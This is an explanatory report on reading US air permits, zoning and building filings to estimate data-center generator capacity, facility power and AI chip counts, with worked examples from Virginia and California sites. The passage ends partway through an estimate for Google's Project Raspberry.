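# Air-quality, zoning and building permits as records of data-center capacity

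## Which permits does a data center need, and what does its capacity mean?

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that holds computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The industry measures a data center's size in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) of electricity, but many operators don't disclose this number. Before a site can open in the United States, the developer normally needs an air permit from a state or local regulator for equipment that burns fuel, and approval from a city or county for the land use and then the buildings. Many of these filings are public, and researchers use their descriptions of machinery and floor space to estimate how much power a site has or will have.

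### Why a data center needs an air permit

Data centers pollute the air through their generators, not their computers. Most draw their electricity from the grid and keep diesel generators for outages. Barnes (2025), in *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality*, puts the typical generator at 2 to 3 MW, and a large site has dozens. *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* (2026), a guide by the law firm Williams Mullen, cites an estimate that Virginia alone has permitted more than 9,000 of these generators at data centers. A growing number of sites also have on-site generation, meaning gas turbines or gas engines at or beside the data center that supply its everyday power.

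Both kinds of equipment release nitrogen oxides (NOx), carbon monoxide, fine particles and volatile organic compounds. NOx usually determines which permit a diesel fleet needs, because diesel engines emit so much of it.

State and local agencies issue most air permits for data centers under the federal Clean Air Act, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, so there is no single national file of them. EPA sets national standards for the main pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. The plan must include a program, known as New Source Review, for examining new sources of pollution before anyone builds them. Once EPA has approved a state or local agency's program, that agency becomes the permitting authority, according to EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements*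 (2026). EPA itself issues permits mainly in Indian country and where a state has no approved program. Some of the local agencies belong to counties, such as Maricopa County in Arizona, which contains Phoenix.

### Potential to emit, and the thresholds

Which air permit a site needs depends on its potential to emit, measured in tons per year for each pollutant. The eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the government's online text of the main federal rule, defines this as the most of a pollutant that a site could release as built and designed to run. Limits on running hours or fuel count as part of the design if regulators can enforce them. A site's actual emissions can be far lower than its potential to emit.

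The emissions ceiling for a gas turbine with no limits is calculated as if it ran all 8,760 hours of the year. Because emergency generators are meant for power cuts, EPA suggests a default of 500 hours a year for them. They usually run much less than that. Barnes puts testing at about 10 hours a year per generator, which is most of a generator's running time in a year without outages. On those figures, a generator's potential emissions are about fifty times its actual emissions in such a year.

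The agency adds up the emissions of every generator on the site and compares the total with a threshold. A site at or above the threshold is a major source, and a site below it is a minor source. There are several thresholds:

- **250 tons a year** is the general line for a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit, the construction permit that a new major source needs in an area that meets the air-quality standards. Data centers fall under this line.
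- **100 tons a year** is the PSD line for 28 listed kinds of plant. One of them is the large fossil-fuel steam power plant. Trinity Consultants' *Powering the Next Generation of Data Centers* (2025) points out that this category takes in combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. Where such a plant belongs to a data center, the plant faces the 100-ton line and the site as a whole the 250-ton line.
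- **100 tons a year** is also the usual line for a federal operating permit under Title V of the Act, as ICAC (2025), a trade association for pollution-control companies, sets out in its overview.
- **Lower lines** apply where the air already fails a standard. In an area with a "serious" ozone problem, the threshold for NOx is 50 tons.

A construction permit authorizes a company to install equipment and sets limits on it. An operating permit governs the equipment once it runs, and for a major source it gathers all the air-quality obligations into one document. Smaller sites often get one permit for both. For example, the *Air Quality Permit* that Georgia's Environmental Protection Division drafted for a company called Data Center Fulton covers "construction and operation" of a site with 26 diesel generators.

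PSD and Title V have different emissions thresholds, so a site can be a major source under one program and a minor source under the other. Georgia EPD's *SIP Application Review* for a Microsoft site records a request to cap NOx at 249 tons a year, which keeps the site a minor source for PSD but still a major source for Title V.

Microsoft asked for that cap, and such requests are normal. A synthetic minor source is a site whose equipment alone would make it a major source, but which accepts enforceable limits that keep it below the major-source threshold. A "true minor" source stays below the threshold without any limits. Most large fleets of emergency generators have synthetic minor permits, according to Williams Mullen. Synthetic minor status saves time and money, because a major source goes through a longer review and, under PSD, must install the best available pollution controls.

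A small example shows how an hours limit does this. Suppose a data center has 40 diesel generators of 3 MW each, or 120 MW in all. The Fulton permit refers to an emission standard of 6.4 grams of NOx and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. Treat all of that as NOx, and assume that the generators run at full load:

- 120,000 kW × 6.4 g = 768 kg, or about 0.85 US tons, for each hour that the whole fleet runs.
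- At the default 500 hours a year, the potential to emit is about 423 tons. The site is a major source on either line.
- With an enforceable limit of 100 hours a year for each generator, it falls to about 85 tons. The site is now a synthetic minor source, below both the 250-ton and the 100-ton lines.

The machines are the same. A fleet twice as large with a limit of 50 hours would also come to 85 tons, so a permit's tonnage is a poor guide to the size of a site unless the limits are given with it.

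Real permits work the same way, with variations. Alabama's environmental agency, ADEM (2025), found that two new groups of generators would take a data center in Montgomery past 100 tons of NOx, and a limit of 500 hours in any 12 months brought the total down to 77.82 tons. Generators can also share a limit. Williams Mullen gives an example of 50 generators sharing 3,000 hours, which one outage of two and a half days would use up. Other sites limit fuel instead. Data Center Fulton asked for a cap of 927,643 gallons of diesel in any 12 months, which Georgia EPD's *SIP Application Review* for that site equates to 99.9 tons of NOx. State rules can also differ from federal ones. Virginia's environmental department, Virginia DEQ (2025), allows emergency generators 500 hours in total for all purposes, while EPA doesn't limit their hours in an emergency.

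The federal rule treats equipment as a single source if it is in the same industrial group, on the same or adjacent land, and under common control. A data center and the gas plant next door may meet all three conditions, in which case the agency adds their emissions together. If a separate company controls the plant, there may be two permits, and a reader who finds only one will miss part of the equipment.

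For standard equipment, an agency can issue a general permit or permit by rule, which sets the conditions once for any qualifying site. These permits involve much less individual review, and Texas has several tiers of them. Public notice of minor-source permits may also shrink. Federal rules now require states to let the public comment on these permits, but in July 2026 EPA proposed leaving that choice to state and local agencies. The change was still a proposal in late November, according to *Title V and the Public Health Role of Permit Plans* (Johansson, 2026).

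### The local approvals, in order

Alongside the air permit, a project goes through a series of local government approvals. Their names and details vary by place, but the order is fairly constant.

Zoning is the first stage. If the zoning code already allows data centers on the parcel, the developer can build "by right", and no elected body has to vote on the use. If it does not, the developer applies for a rezoning, which usually requires a public hearing and a vote by the city council or county board. Many codes also offer a special or conditional use permit, which lets a board approve a particular project and attach conditions to it. Most Texas counties have no general zoning power, so a project outside city limits there may skip this stage.

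The site plan comes next. This drawing fixes where the buildings, roads, drainage, generator yards and any electrical substation will go, and it normally gives each building's floor area and height. Planning staff or a planning commission checks it against the code.

Building permits follow, often one for each building or phase. The developer submits construction drawings, and the building department checks them for structural and fire safety. Electrical permits cover the wiring, transformers and switchgear, and may be part of the building permit or filed separately. Inspectors visit during construction.

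The certificate of occupancy comes last. The building department issues it after the final inspections, and it allows people to use the building. The department may issue a temporary or partial certificate so that one hall can open while contractors are still fitting out the next.

The air permit has no fixed place in this order. A developer needs it before installing the generators but can start the building earlier. Nasi and Wussow (2026), in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, describe EPA guidance from September 2025 that allows work on the "core and shell" of a building while the air permit is pending, as long as nobody installs the emitting equipment, its foundations or its piping.

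### What "capacity" can mean

Each of these documents may contain a figure in megawatts, or information that a reader can convert into one. But "the capacity of a data center" can refer to at least five quantities.

**Generator nameplate capacity** is the backup generators' maximum output, as rated by the manufacturer. Microsoft's filing for a site in Wisconsin lists 39 generators of 3,000 kW each, or 117 MW in total. That filing gives electrical output, but others may give the engine's mechanical power, which is somewhat higher.

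**Turbine nameplate capacity** is the same kind of rating for the turbines of an on-site power plant. These turbines power the data center every day, unlike the diesel generators, which are kept for power failures.

**Facility power** is all the electricity that the data center can draw, including cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment.

**IT power** is the part of facility power that reaches the computing equipment. It is the most useful of the five for estimating how many chips a site can hold. Facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). Operators more often publish an average PUE for the year, which tends to be lower because cooling uses less electricity in mild weather than on the hottest afternoon.

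**Actual consumption** is what the meter records. It changes from hour to hour and normally stays below facility power, because computers are not all busy at once and a new hall may be half empty.

Nameplate figures and facility power also differ because of redundancy, the practice of installing more equipment than the load needs. Engineers call the amount the load needs N. A design with one spare unit is N+1, and one with a complete duplicate set is 2N. A large site may apply N+1 to each hall or block of equipment separately, so it has many spares in total.

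A hypothetical data center with 60 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.3 needs 78 MW of facility power, which 26 generators of 3 MW each can supply. The owner buys 27 generators for N+1 redundancy or 52 for 2N. If the site also makes its own everyday power with 30 MW turbines, three cover the load and the owner adds a fourth as a spare.

| Quantity | In this example |
|---|---|
| Actual consumption, yearly average (assumed) | 55 MW |
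| IT power | 60 MW |
| Facility power | 78 MW |
| Generator nameplate, N+1 | 81 MW |
| Turbine nameplate, N+1 | 120 MW |
| Generator nameplate, 2N | 156 MW |

Every number in the table is a correct answer to some question about capacity, and the largest is nearly three times the smallest.

A real site in Covington, Georgia, has the same ambiguity. The data center's developer, Serverfarm, applied for 36 diesel generators of 3.3 MW and one of 2.5 MW, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *VoltaGrid and Serverfarm Enforcement Request* (2026). Their combined backup nameplate capacity is 121.3 MW. A separate company, VoltaGrid, applied to run 33 gas generators next door as a 90 MW plant until the grid connection arrives, according to Rives (2026), *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*. Adding the two figures to get 211 MW would be a mistake, because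 the diesels replace the everyday supply when it fails. Neither figure alone gives the facility power or the IT power.

Capacity is hard to read from these permits because they serve other purposes. An air agency asks for each generator's rating to calculate emissions, but it has no comparable need to know how much of the electricity will reach a computer. The permit's emission limits reflect legal thresholds as much as the site. For example, Fulton's 26 generators and the Wisconsin site's 39 both have caps of about 100 tons. A planning commission looks at height, noise and traffic, and a building inspector checks whether the wiring is safe. Even in Texas, where the University of Houston Law Center describes the air permit as the main state approval for large off-grid power campuses, the permit is still a pollution control. Capacity appears in these files only where another calculation requires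 a number, so anyone estimating it has to work out first which of the five quantities that number measures.

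## What does an air permit say about backup generators?

Most air permits for data centers cover diesel backup generators, so the capacity figure they give is the generators' nameplate capacity. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers and the fullest public record of their generators. An ordinary permit from that record shows how much a reader can learn about capacity from each field, and where they can go wrong.

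### One permit, field by field

On August 5, 2024, Virginia DEQ issued a 17-page permit to "Gainesville (MNZ03) Data Center" in Prince William County.

The applicant field contains only that name, but the agency's online permit list identifies registration number 74236 as a Microsoft site. Virginia DEQ's permit for Gainesville Crossing, another campus in the county, lists five companies, GCDC Purchaser Phase 1 LLC through Phase 5 LLC. Those names suggest five phases of construction but don't identify who will use the computers. The applicant field doesn't give capacity in megawatts, but a researcher needs it, along with the registration number, to gather all the permits for one campus without counting any twice.

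The Gainesville permit lists a mailing address in Leesburg, in Loudoun County, and a site address in Bristow, in Prince William County, so mapping the mailing address would put the generators in the wrong county. According to JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, one permit in the state covers a whole site rather than a single building, so the generators on one list may serve several buildings. Some states' files are more precise. For a CyrusOne data center, the Washington Department of Ecology gives the surveyed boundary of the land and explains that 42 engines will support two main buildings.

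The equipment list is the most useful part:

| Equipment | Number | Engine power, each | Electrical output, each | Electrical total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar C175-16 generator | 20 | 4,376 hp | 3,100 kW | 62,000 kW |
| Caterpillar C27 generator | 1 | 1,114 hp | 750 kW | 750 kW |
| John Deere 4045 fire pump | 2 | up to 140 hp | none | 0 |

The total is 62.75 MW. The permit lists each engine's mechanical power in brake horsepower (bhp) and each generator's electrical output in kilowatts (ekW). One horsepower is 0.746 kW, so the larger engine produces 3,263 kW of mechanical power, and its generator converts 95% of that into electricity. The smaller unit converts 90%. If a permit lists only horsepower, a reader can estimate the electrical output in kilowatts by multiplying by 0.746 and subtracting 5 to 10%, or look up the make and model in the manufacturer's data sheet.

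Some engines on such a list don't back up computers. The fire pumps move water, and the single 750 kW generator is probably for offices or building systems. In its application for a Loudoun County site called VA2, the developer Vantage listed 40 emergency generators of 2,750 kW each and two "black start" generators of the same size, according to Virginia DEQ (2026). Black-start generators start a power plant when the grid is down, in this case eight gas turbines. Counting every diesel engine as backup would therefore overstate the site's backup capacity by 5.5 MW.

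The emission tier is EPA's grade for how much a diesel engine pollutes. Gainesville's generators are Tier 2, so they control NOx through the design of the engine. Tier 4 generators usually treat the exhaust as well. Tier 2 units release roughly nine times as much NOx as Tier 4 units, according to Latitude Media. The tier doesn't affect electrical output, but it can suggest which generators are spares. In a January 2025 memo, Virginia DEQ observed that most data centers have two spare generators (N+2), and suggested Tier 4 for the N units that carry the load and Tier 2 for the spares. If a developer followed that suggestion, the combined capacity of the Tier 4 generators approximates the load. Gainesville's generators are all Tier 2, so the tier can't be used to identify spares there.

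The fuel is diesel, or a renewable substitute made from vegetable oil, which points to backup rather than everyday power.

The Gainesville permit sets several limits, some tighter than others. Each generator may run 500 hours a year for all purposes, including at most 21 hours of scheduled testing. All the generators together may burn 633,310 gallons of fuel in any 365 days and emit 90.04 tons of NOx a year. The permit also limits hourly NOx emissions to 57.89 pounds for each large generator and 14.74 pounds for the small one. Running together at those rates, the generators would emit 1,173 pounds an hour and reach the annual NOx limit after about 154 hours, well short of the 500 hours each may run. The fuel limit is about as tight as the annual NOx limit. Spread over 154 hours, it allows each large generator about 200 gallons an hour, a plausible rate for an engine of that size at full load.

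So the fleet can't run at full load for the 500 hours. A reader who assumed it could, and calculated its capacity from the 90 tons and the same emission rate, would get 19 MW, less than a third of the real capacity.

The Gainesville permit does not include stack data or a site plan. These are normally in the application, because the agency uses the height of each exhaust stack and the buildings around it to predict how the smoke will spread. Trinity Consultants' *Oregon DEQ Tier 4 Fast-Track Air Permit Pathway for Data Centers* describes the Oregon regulator's tool for setting a site's fuel limits from stack height, building height and engine fuel use. A researcher estimating capacity can use a table of stacks as a second count of the generators. A site plan shows which building each row of generators stands beside, and the researcher can compare it with aerial photographs.

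The ratings in the Gainesville equipment list are "for informational purposes only" and are not enforceable, so Microsoft might install slightly different equipment. The permit requires Microsoft to tell the agency when it starts installing generators in each building, and later to report the make, serial number and engine power of every unit. Those notices are better evidence of what is on the site than the permit, though a researcher may have to request them under the state's freedom of information law.

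### Virginia's list and its totals

Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026) identifies Gainesville as Microsoft's. As of September 8, 2026, the list had about 195 rows, each with a site name, registration number, issue date, permit program, county and regional office. It has no column for megawatts or the number of generators. Rows don't match data centers one to one, because Visa's site in Loudoun County takes up four rows and a single Amazon row may cover seven buildings. Nearly every row is a minor-source permit, and only two are Title V permits. The list excludes pending applications.

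Getting a total requires reading the permits or asking the agency for its data. In December 2024, JLARC put Virginia's total at about 8,000 generators. In September 2025, state officials told the Chesapeake Bay Journal that they had permitted 5,447 in Loudoun County alone, with more than 13.6 GW of capacity, according to an article carried by The BayNet. By the end of 2025, the state had over 10,500 units and 27 GW, according to *Diesel Generators at Data Centers*, a report by the policy organization Better Data Center Project. Loudoun therefore had about half of Virginia's permitted backup capacity.

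The county and state totals both work out to an average of about 2.5 MW per generator. Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs*, a survey of the state's permits, reports the same average and around 10,500 generators. JLARC's average of 54 generators per site is higher than Sierra Club's average of around 20 per data center, probably because JLARC counted permitted sites and Sierra Club counted individual buildings.

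The newest count is higher again, at over 13,000 generators. Virginia Conservation Network's *Data Center Siting Transparency* (2026), published in August, cites state records for this number, and the Piedmont Environmental Council gives the same one. Neither source gives the generators' capacity, but at 2.5 MW each, 13,000 would total about 33 GW.

All of these totals cover permitted equipment, some of which doesn't exist yet. The Gainesville permit lapses if construction hasn't begun within 18 months, unless the agency grants an extension, so a few permits in any count may never lead to a generator. The agency's database also doesn't separate generators by fuel, so the Loudoun figure may include some gas units.

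### The filings before July 2026

Since July 1, 2026, applications for new generators at Virginia data centers have had to meet a stricter engine standard. Under the Code of Virginia's *Permits for data centers; emission limits for certain engine-generator sets* (2026), the agency may issue a permit only if every generator's emission limit is at least as low as a "Tier 4 equivalent" unit achieves. Such a unit uses selective catalytic reduction to control NOx, an oxidation catalyst for carbon monoxide and a filter for soot. The agency had already made these three controls its default in guidance that took effect in April. The bill had also proposed batteries as the first source of backup power and a cap of 500 hours a year on diesel generators, but lawmakers passed only the engine standard, according to Canary Media's *Virginia slaps data centers with big new tax*.

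The standard depends on the application date, which gave developers a reason to file early. Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law* (2026) used a freedom of information request to find 19 applications from that spring, nearly two thirds of them from the last two weeks of June. Together they proposed 2.8 GW of generators. Seven were for new campuses, totaling nearly 1.8 GW. The other 12 were for expansions, which ranged from one or two generators to 187 at a Vantage site in Loudoun.

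The largest new campus was Project Hercules in Appomattox County. On April 9, the day after the governor signed the law, its developer, AVAIO Digital, applied for 280 generators with a combined capacity of 840 MW, or 3 MW each.

Google applied on May 13 for an air permit for Project Raspberry in Botetourt County, covering 129 generators with a combined capacity of 349 MW. The capacity figure was new to the public. In March, Google's spokesperson had told Cardinal News (2026) that the campus would need more than the 79 MW from a nearby wind farm, but could not say how much more. The 349 MW is the generators' nameplate capacity, not the facility's power demand, but it indicates a project much larger than 79 MW. Virginia DEQ's *Google's Project Raspberry* describes three data center buildings of about 300,000 square feet each and three substations. If Google divides the generators evenly, each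 building will have 43 of them and about 116 MW of backup.

An application for a new campus may cover only part of it. Google's filing for Project Skye in Chesterfield County, for example, included 21 generators for one of a possible four buildings.

The new standard will also change how permits describe backup generators. In Virginia, Tier 2 generators may run only for emergencies and testing, while Tier 4 generators may also run at other times, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*. Sierra Club's *Looser Rules, Dirtier Air* (2026) counted about 1,900 diesel generators that the state had already approved as "non-emergency" units by January. The state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) expects that label on most backup generators in applications from July onward, according to Trinity Consultants' *Virginia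 DEQ Initiate the Process to Revise Presumptive BACT*. The label alone doesn't show that a site makes its own everyday power. New permits will also lose the hint about redundancy, because spare generators will have to be as clean as the ones that carry the load.

### Why tons of pollution are a poor guide to size

Hercules would be allowed to emit 96 tons of NOx a year, Raspberry 99 and Gainesville 90, yet Hercules has more than 13 times the generator capacity of Gainesville. The limits are similar because Hercules's generators would run for fewer hours, the same tradeoff as in the earlier example of 40 generators.

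For Hercules, the calculation starts with the standard of 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour from the Fulton example:

- 840,000 kW × 6.4 g = 5,376 kg, or about 5.9 US tons, for each hour at full load.
- 96 tons ÷ 5.9 tons an hour = about 16 hours a year.

The answer depends on the emission rate. The 6.4-gram figure is an average over several loads in a certification test, and an engine at full load can emit more. Gainesville's hourly limits equal about 8.5 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, Hercules would have only 12 hours.

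| Site | Generator nameplate | NOx, tons a year | Full-load hours at 6.4 g/kWh | Full-load hours at 8.5 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hercules | 840 MW | 96 | 16 | 12 |
| Project Raspberry | 349 MW | 99 | 40 | 30 |
| Gainesville MNZ03 | 62.75 MW | 90 | 203 | 154 |

There is some evidence that Hercules's engines resemble Gainesville's. AVAIO's application also lists 12 tons of carbon monoxide a year. At Gainesville's hourly rate, the engines would emit that much in about 12 hours, the same result as for NOx. The two results would be very different if AVAIO had planned catalysts for NOx alone. The match isn't proof, because annual limits can assume a mixture of loads.

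A limit of 12 or 16 hours leaves little time for outages after routine testing. Operators told JLARC that they test each generator for 10 to 30 minutes a month and for one to four hours once a year, or 3 to 10 hours a year in total. Hercules could use up the rest of its allowance in an outage of less than a day. In practice the allowance would last longer, because tests don't always run at full load and a fleet with spare generators can spread the load across more machines during an outage.

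Tonnages from before and after July 2026 are not directly comparable, because cleaner engines can run longer within the same emissions limit. If Hercules's generators emitted a ninth as much NOx, the same 96 tons would allow about 146 hours at full load. AVAIO could instead keep to 16 hours and request 11 tons. The reduction would be smaller in short runs, since JLARC reports reductions of up to 90% for long run times.

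A statewide average is not a reliable way to estimate a site's generator capacity from its permitted emissions. Sierra Club's survey found that Virginia's permits allow nearly 13,000 tons of NOx, or about half a ton per megawatt of generators. Applying that ratio to Hercules gives an estimate of 190 MW, less than a quarter of the true figure. For Gainesville, it gives about 180 MW, nearly three times the true figure.

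Actual emissions are no better as a measure of size. JLARC found that in 2023 data-center generators in Virginia emitted only 7% of what their permits allowed, mostly from maintenance testing. Operators typically reported no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting one to five hours. For a site with Gainesville's limits, 7% would be equivalent to running the generators at full load for about 11 hours.

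The 7% is an average from a year with few outages. Some sites in Northern Virginia already emit 30% or more of their permitted amounts, according to VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions*, which reports on research at Virginia Commonwealth University. A high percentage could mean a long outage, a lot of testing or a low permit limit. In a year without outages, a half-empty data center and a full one with the same generators could report almost the same tonnage.

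## How is a generator fleet turned into an estimate of power demand?

From the 349 MW of backup generators at Google's Project Raspberry, a researcher can estimate how much power the campus will need and how many AI chips it could hold. The calculation has five steps:

1. Total nameplate capacity = the sum of (number of generators × electrical rating of each)
2. Backup capacity = total nameplate capacity − generators that don't back up the data center
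3. Facility power = backup capacity × (generators needed ÷ generators installed)
4. IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE
5. Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The formulas for IT power and chips come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how that research group estimates the size of large AI data centers.

### What goes into each step

The sum in step 1 depends on which rating the permit lists. A diesel generator can produce more power in a short emergency than continuously. In the California Energy Commission's *Great Oaks South Backup Generating Facility Small Power Plant Exemption* (2021), a licensing decision for a data center in San Jose, the same generator has a peak rating of 3.25 MW and a continuous rating of 2.5 MW. Using the peak rating makes the total 30% larger.

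Step 2 removes, for example, black-start units and generators that supply temporary everyday power. S&P Global reported on an Amazon site in North Carolina with 649 diesel generators. The utility Duke had agreed to lease and run 57 as the site's main supply for less than a year, until a grid connection was ready. The other 592 were for backup. Generators for lighting, offices and fire alarms should stay in the sum, because those services are part of facility power and dividing by peak PUE removes them later.

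Step 3 usually requires assuming how many generators are spares, because many air permits don't include that number. If a site needs 26 generators and has 27, facility power is 96% of backup capacity. With one spare for every four generators needed, it is 80%, and with a full duplicate set, it is 50%.

For step 4, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. It bases these defaults partly on yearly averages, which tend to be slightly below the peak. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, while an Uptime Institute survey found an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more.

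In step 5, chip power is the maximum rated power of the AI chip alone. The server overhead adds the power used by the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, adds the power used by computing equipment outside the AI servers. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into a factor of 1.74, based on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. Nvidia rates each chip in that rack at up to 1.2 kW, so each needs about 2.1 kW of IT power.

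Older chips need less power. Globaia's *datacenter buildout* lists 17.3 MW for an xAI site in Atlanta with 11,000 Nvidia H100 chips and about 1,448 of the earlier A100s, which is 1.4 kW per chip. Epoch AI's formula produces the same number from Nvidia's server ratings, but the match doesn't test the formula because the listed figure is not a meter reading.

### How much spare capacity real sites have

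California's licensing files give both the installed generators and the largest load they would serve, so a measured ratio can replace the guess in step 3. The California Energy Commission licenses fuel-burning power plants that can generate 50 MW or more, and it treats a data center's backup generators as one plant. Its *Small Power Plant Exemption (SPPE) for AVAIO Pittsburg Backup Generating Facility* (2025) explains that a plant of up to 100 MW can get an exemption that leaves the permitting to local agencies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *data centers in california* (2026) counts 19 data centers that use between 50 and 100 MW.

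The commission has to decide how much power the generators could produce. At Great Oaks South, they can't send electricity to the grid, so they can't produce more than the data center draws. The commission therefore uses the facility power, which is the building's maximum demand with every computer at full load and cooling at its peak on the hottest, most humid day.

Great Oaks South belongs to a subsidiary of Equinix, which rents out data-center space. It would have 36 generators of 3.25 MW and three of 0.5 MW, for a total of 118.5 MW. Its maximum demand would be 99 MW, or 84% of that total. Each of the three buildings would have 12 of the large generators. If the buildings share the load equally, each needs 33 MW, which takes 11 generators and leaves one spare. The generators' continuous ratings add up to only 91.5 MW, which is less than the maximum demand, so a permit that listed only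 those ratings would make the fleet look too small.

CA3, a data center that Vantage proposed in Santa Clara, provides a check on the redundancy formula because its number of spare generators is known. The California Energy Commission's *CA3 Backup Generating Facility* (2022) lists 44 generators of 2.75 MW each, or 121 MW in all, and a maximum load of 96 MW, which is 79% of that capacity. Forty of the generators, including eight spares, serve the computer halls. The other four, including two spares, serve the offices, emergency systems and some cooling equipment. The 34 generators that are not spares total 93.5 MW, within 3% of the stated load.

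Three other California projects have slightly lower ratios. CEQAnet, the state's database of environmental reviews, gives the figures for one in its entry *Mission College Data Center* and also covers another, the Bowers site. The California Energy Commission describes the third, a Santa Clara building called LDC.

| Site | Generators | Installed | Maximum load | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oaks South | 36 × 3.25 MW, 3 × 0.5 MW | 118.5 MW | 99.0 MW | 84% |
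| CA3 | 44 × 2.75 MW | 121.0 MW | 96.0 MW | 79% |
| LDC | 43 × 3 MW, 1 × 1 MW | 130.0 MW | 99.8 MW | 77% |
| Bowers | 32 × 3 MW | 96.0 MW | 72.0 MW | 75% |
| Mission College | 43 × 2.5 MW | 107.5 MW | 78.1 MW | 73% |

For Bowers and Mission College, the load column gives the stated limit on generator output. The average ratio for the five sites is 77%, and none is close to the 50% that a full duplicate set of generators would give.

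The sample is small and not very varied. Every project had a reason to stay below 100 MW, and several of the developers rent space to tenants who pay for reliability. The Great Oaks decision describes the extra generators as providing "increased statistical reliability to be used for marketing". A company that houses its own computers might buy fewer spare generators.

The ratio can also be much higher. The City of San José describes a project with 224 gas generators of 0.45 MW each. They total 100.8 MW for a maximum load of 99 MW, so the load is 98% of generator capacity. Because the units are so small, the four spares add less than 2 MW. The developer also plans to run the generators to relieve the grid, so this is not an ordinary backup fleet.

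The California Energy Commission defines the "capacity" of a backup plant as the load, not the generators' nameplate rating. It lists CA3 as a 96 MW project, and the AVAIO Pittsburg order refers to 92 MW of emergency generation, which matches that site's maximum demand. A researcher who mistook the 92 MW for a nameplate figure and multiplied it by 77% would be allowing for spare generators twice.

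### Business Insider's national estimate

Business Insider used a shorter version of this method to estimate the electricity use of data centers nationwide from their air permits. It assumed that a site's maximum demand is 50 to 80% of its generator capacity and that its average demand is half the maximum. Average demand is therefore 25 to 40% of generator capacity, and multiplying it by the 8,760 hours in a year gives annual consumption.

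*American Data Centers* (2025), from the software blog marksblogg, extracted the 2025 dataset from the code of the outlet's interactive map. The dataset labels the low estimate "2N" and the high one "N+1". But an 80% ratio implies one spare for every four generators needed, as in CA3's computer halls, which is more redundancy than a single spare for a whole fleet.

One record covers an Apple site in Mesa, Arizona, whose permit is in the name of Platypus Development LLC. The record lists a total of 249,715 horsepower, or 186.2 MW. The estimated average use is 46.6 to 74.5 MW, or 0.41 to 0.65 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) a year.

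The conversion treats the engines' mechanical power as electricity, which overstates output by roughly 5 to 10%. A more serious problem is that the reporter's notes don't match the total that Business Insider used. They list 57 engines of 5,646 horsepower and 12 smaller ones, which add up to 356,969 horsepower, or 43% more. One of the two totals could be an error, or they could come from different versions of the permit. The discrepancy changes the estimate almost as much as the choice between 50 and 80%.

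The national totals were 149.6 to 239.3 TWh in 2025 and 224.3 to 358.8 TWh in the 2026 update. Working backward gives the generator capacity behind them:

- 2025, low end: 149.6 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 17.1 GW of average use, and 17.1 ÷ 0.25 = 68 GW of generators.
- 2025, high end: 239.3 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 27.3 GW, and 27.3 ÷ 0.40 = 68 GW.
- 2026, low end: 224.3 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 25.6 GW, and 25.6 ÷ 0.25 = 102 GW.
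- 2026, high end: 358.8 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 41.0 GW, and 41.0 ÷ 0.40 = 102 GW.

Each pair gives the same answer, so the national range comes entirely from the redundancy assumption. Generator capacity grew by half between the two editions, while the number of sites grew by only 14%, from 1,240 to the 1,416 in Business Insider's *See if there's a data center near you* (2026). Either the added sites are very large, averaging nearly 200 MW of generators each, or existing sites expanded too. The 27 GW that Virginia had permitted by the end of 2025 would be about a quarter of the newer total.

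Data centers in the United States used 183 TWh in 2024, according to Pew Research Center. That falls inside the 2025 range and equals an average of about 21 GW, or 31% of the 68 GW. The agreement is encouraging, but it is a weak test because errors may cancel out. The permits include unfinished and half-empty buildings, which raises the estimate, but some records withhold the generator capacity, which lowers it.

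*America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate that doesn't use permits. A Harvard-led study found 403 of the largest data centers in satellite images and estimated that they used 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025. That is an average of 23 MW per site. The study covers a different set of sites and relies on its own assumptions about how they run, so its total can't confirm or refute the permit-based one. A direct comparison would require adding up the generators at the same 403 sites.

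Amazon called Business Insider's method misleading because it includes a range of estimates, and QTS, a data-center developer, objected that its current electricity use is lower than the estimates. Business Insider says it developed the method in close consultation with industry and academic experts, and it describes its estimates as projections of future use.

QTS's point is correct for anyone who reads the figures as current consumption. The map includes approved data centers that haven't been built yet, and a new building can take years to fill. Amazon's objection is weaker, because the outlet doesn't know how many spares each site has and a single number would hide that uncertainty.

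The range is, if anything, too narrow, because it covers different levels of redundancy but only one level of average use, half of maximum demand. The San Jose gas project's expected load is 77 MW, or 78% of its 99 MW maximum. A site that ran at that level and had one spare for every four generators needed would use 62% of its generator capacity, far above the range's upper limit of 40%.

### A worked example: Project Raspberry

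For Raspberry's 349 MW, Business Insider's formula gives a maximum demand of 175 to 279 MW and average use of 87 to 140 MW, or about 0.8 to 1.2 TWh a year. Getting to a number of chips takes more assumptions:

- Google installs all 129 generators, and the 349 MW is their electrical output at the emergency rating.
- All of them back up the campus, and together they cover its whole load.
- Facility power is 77% of nameplate capacity, the average of the five California sites.
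- Peak PUE is 1.2, Epoch AI's default for Google.
- All the IT power goes to AI chips and the equipment that supports them.
- Each chip is rated at 1.2 kW and needs 1.74 times that, or 2.09 kW, of IT power.

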